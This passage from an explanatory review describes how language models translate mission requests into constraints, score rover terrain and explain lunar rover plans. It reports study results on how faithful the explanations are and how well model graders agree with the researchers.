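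A language model can also translate a written request into constraints. In *Semantic Constraint Synthesis for Adaptive Trajectory Optimization via Large Language Models* (2026), a model turns a mission requirement into a mathematical expression and then into code, and a numerical solver calculates the spacecraft's path. The researchers tested this on a simulated meeting between two spacecraft. Ye, Luebbers and Gombolay, in *A Natural Language Interface for Multi-Constraint Spatiotemporal Planning*, divide the work similarly outside spaceflight, using a conventional scheduler and route planner.

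This approach would suit operators who already plan with constraints, because they could read each constraint before the scheduler used it. If the scheduler then rejected an activity, a tool like Crosscheck could still find the conflict. The risk is that the model mistranslates a request. Suppose a scientist wants a 30-minute picture to end at least an hour before sunset, which is at 18:30. The constraint should say that the picture must end by 17:30. If the model writes that it must start by 17:30, the scheduler may let it run until 18:00. Every automatic check will pass because the plan satisfies the constraint as written, so somebody has to compare the constraint with the request.

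Requests also leave things out, as Perseverance's team found when it tried to get scientists to state what they wanted. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a system for planning how one spacecraft approaches another, has the language model mark whatever the operator did not specify, and the planning software must then fill it in. The marks could show operators which parts of a plan came from the request and which the software added. MAPGEN's interface hid this distinction when the planner chose an order for activities by itself.

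For driving, the learned model can rate the terrain while a conventional planner draws the route. In *OWLS*, Ku, Tevere and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to score every pixel of a camera image for how easily a rover could cross it, and a planner then finds the fastest path. They tested this on a rover on Earth and on 200 simulated terrains. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a terrain model trained on about 500 sols of Perseverance's driving and tested on a similar rover on Earth. With either method, an engineer could see that the planner avoided a patch of ground because it scored poorly, but would still be unsure why the model gave it that score.

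### Asking a language model to explain a plan

In *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026), a conventional planner chose where a simulated lunar rover would drill and how it would get there, and a language model answered questions about the plan instead of writing it. The model could look up documents and the planner's code, and rerun the planner under different conditions.

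This allowed it to answer some of the questions MAPGEN's operators had wanted to ask. The rover had 24 hours to visit three drilling sites, and the planner's route took 20.15 hours. If a scientist asked for another order, the assistant could have the planner calculate that route. In one test, the new order took 24.45 hours, which was over the limit.

The researchers asked each of 115 questions four times. GPT-5.4's answers were faithful to the planner's output and the documents 90.9 per cent of the time when it had its tools and documents, and 26.7 per cent when it had only the question. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked the answers. Its marks matched the researchers' own judgement on 87.8 per cent of a sample of 50 answers, so the 90.9 per cent is approximate. When the two models swapped roles, Claude scored 65.3 per cent, but that score is hard to interpret because GPT-5.4's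 marks matched the researchers' judgement only half the time.

The assistant was consistent when it looked up a number or reran the planner, but less reliable when asked how the planner worked or why a path went a certain way. Asked in different words how the planner weighed the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about that amount, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly said that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. Ho and colleagues could identify the wrong answer because the formula was in the planner's code. Engineers have no such formula for checking explanations of the Mars routes that Claude wrote.
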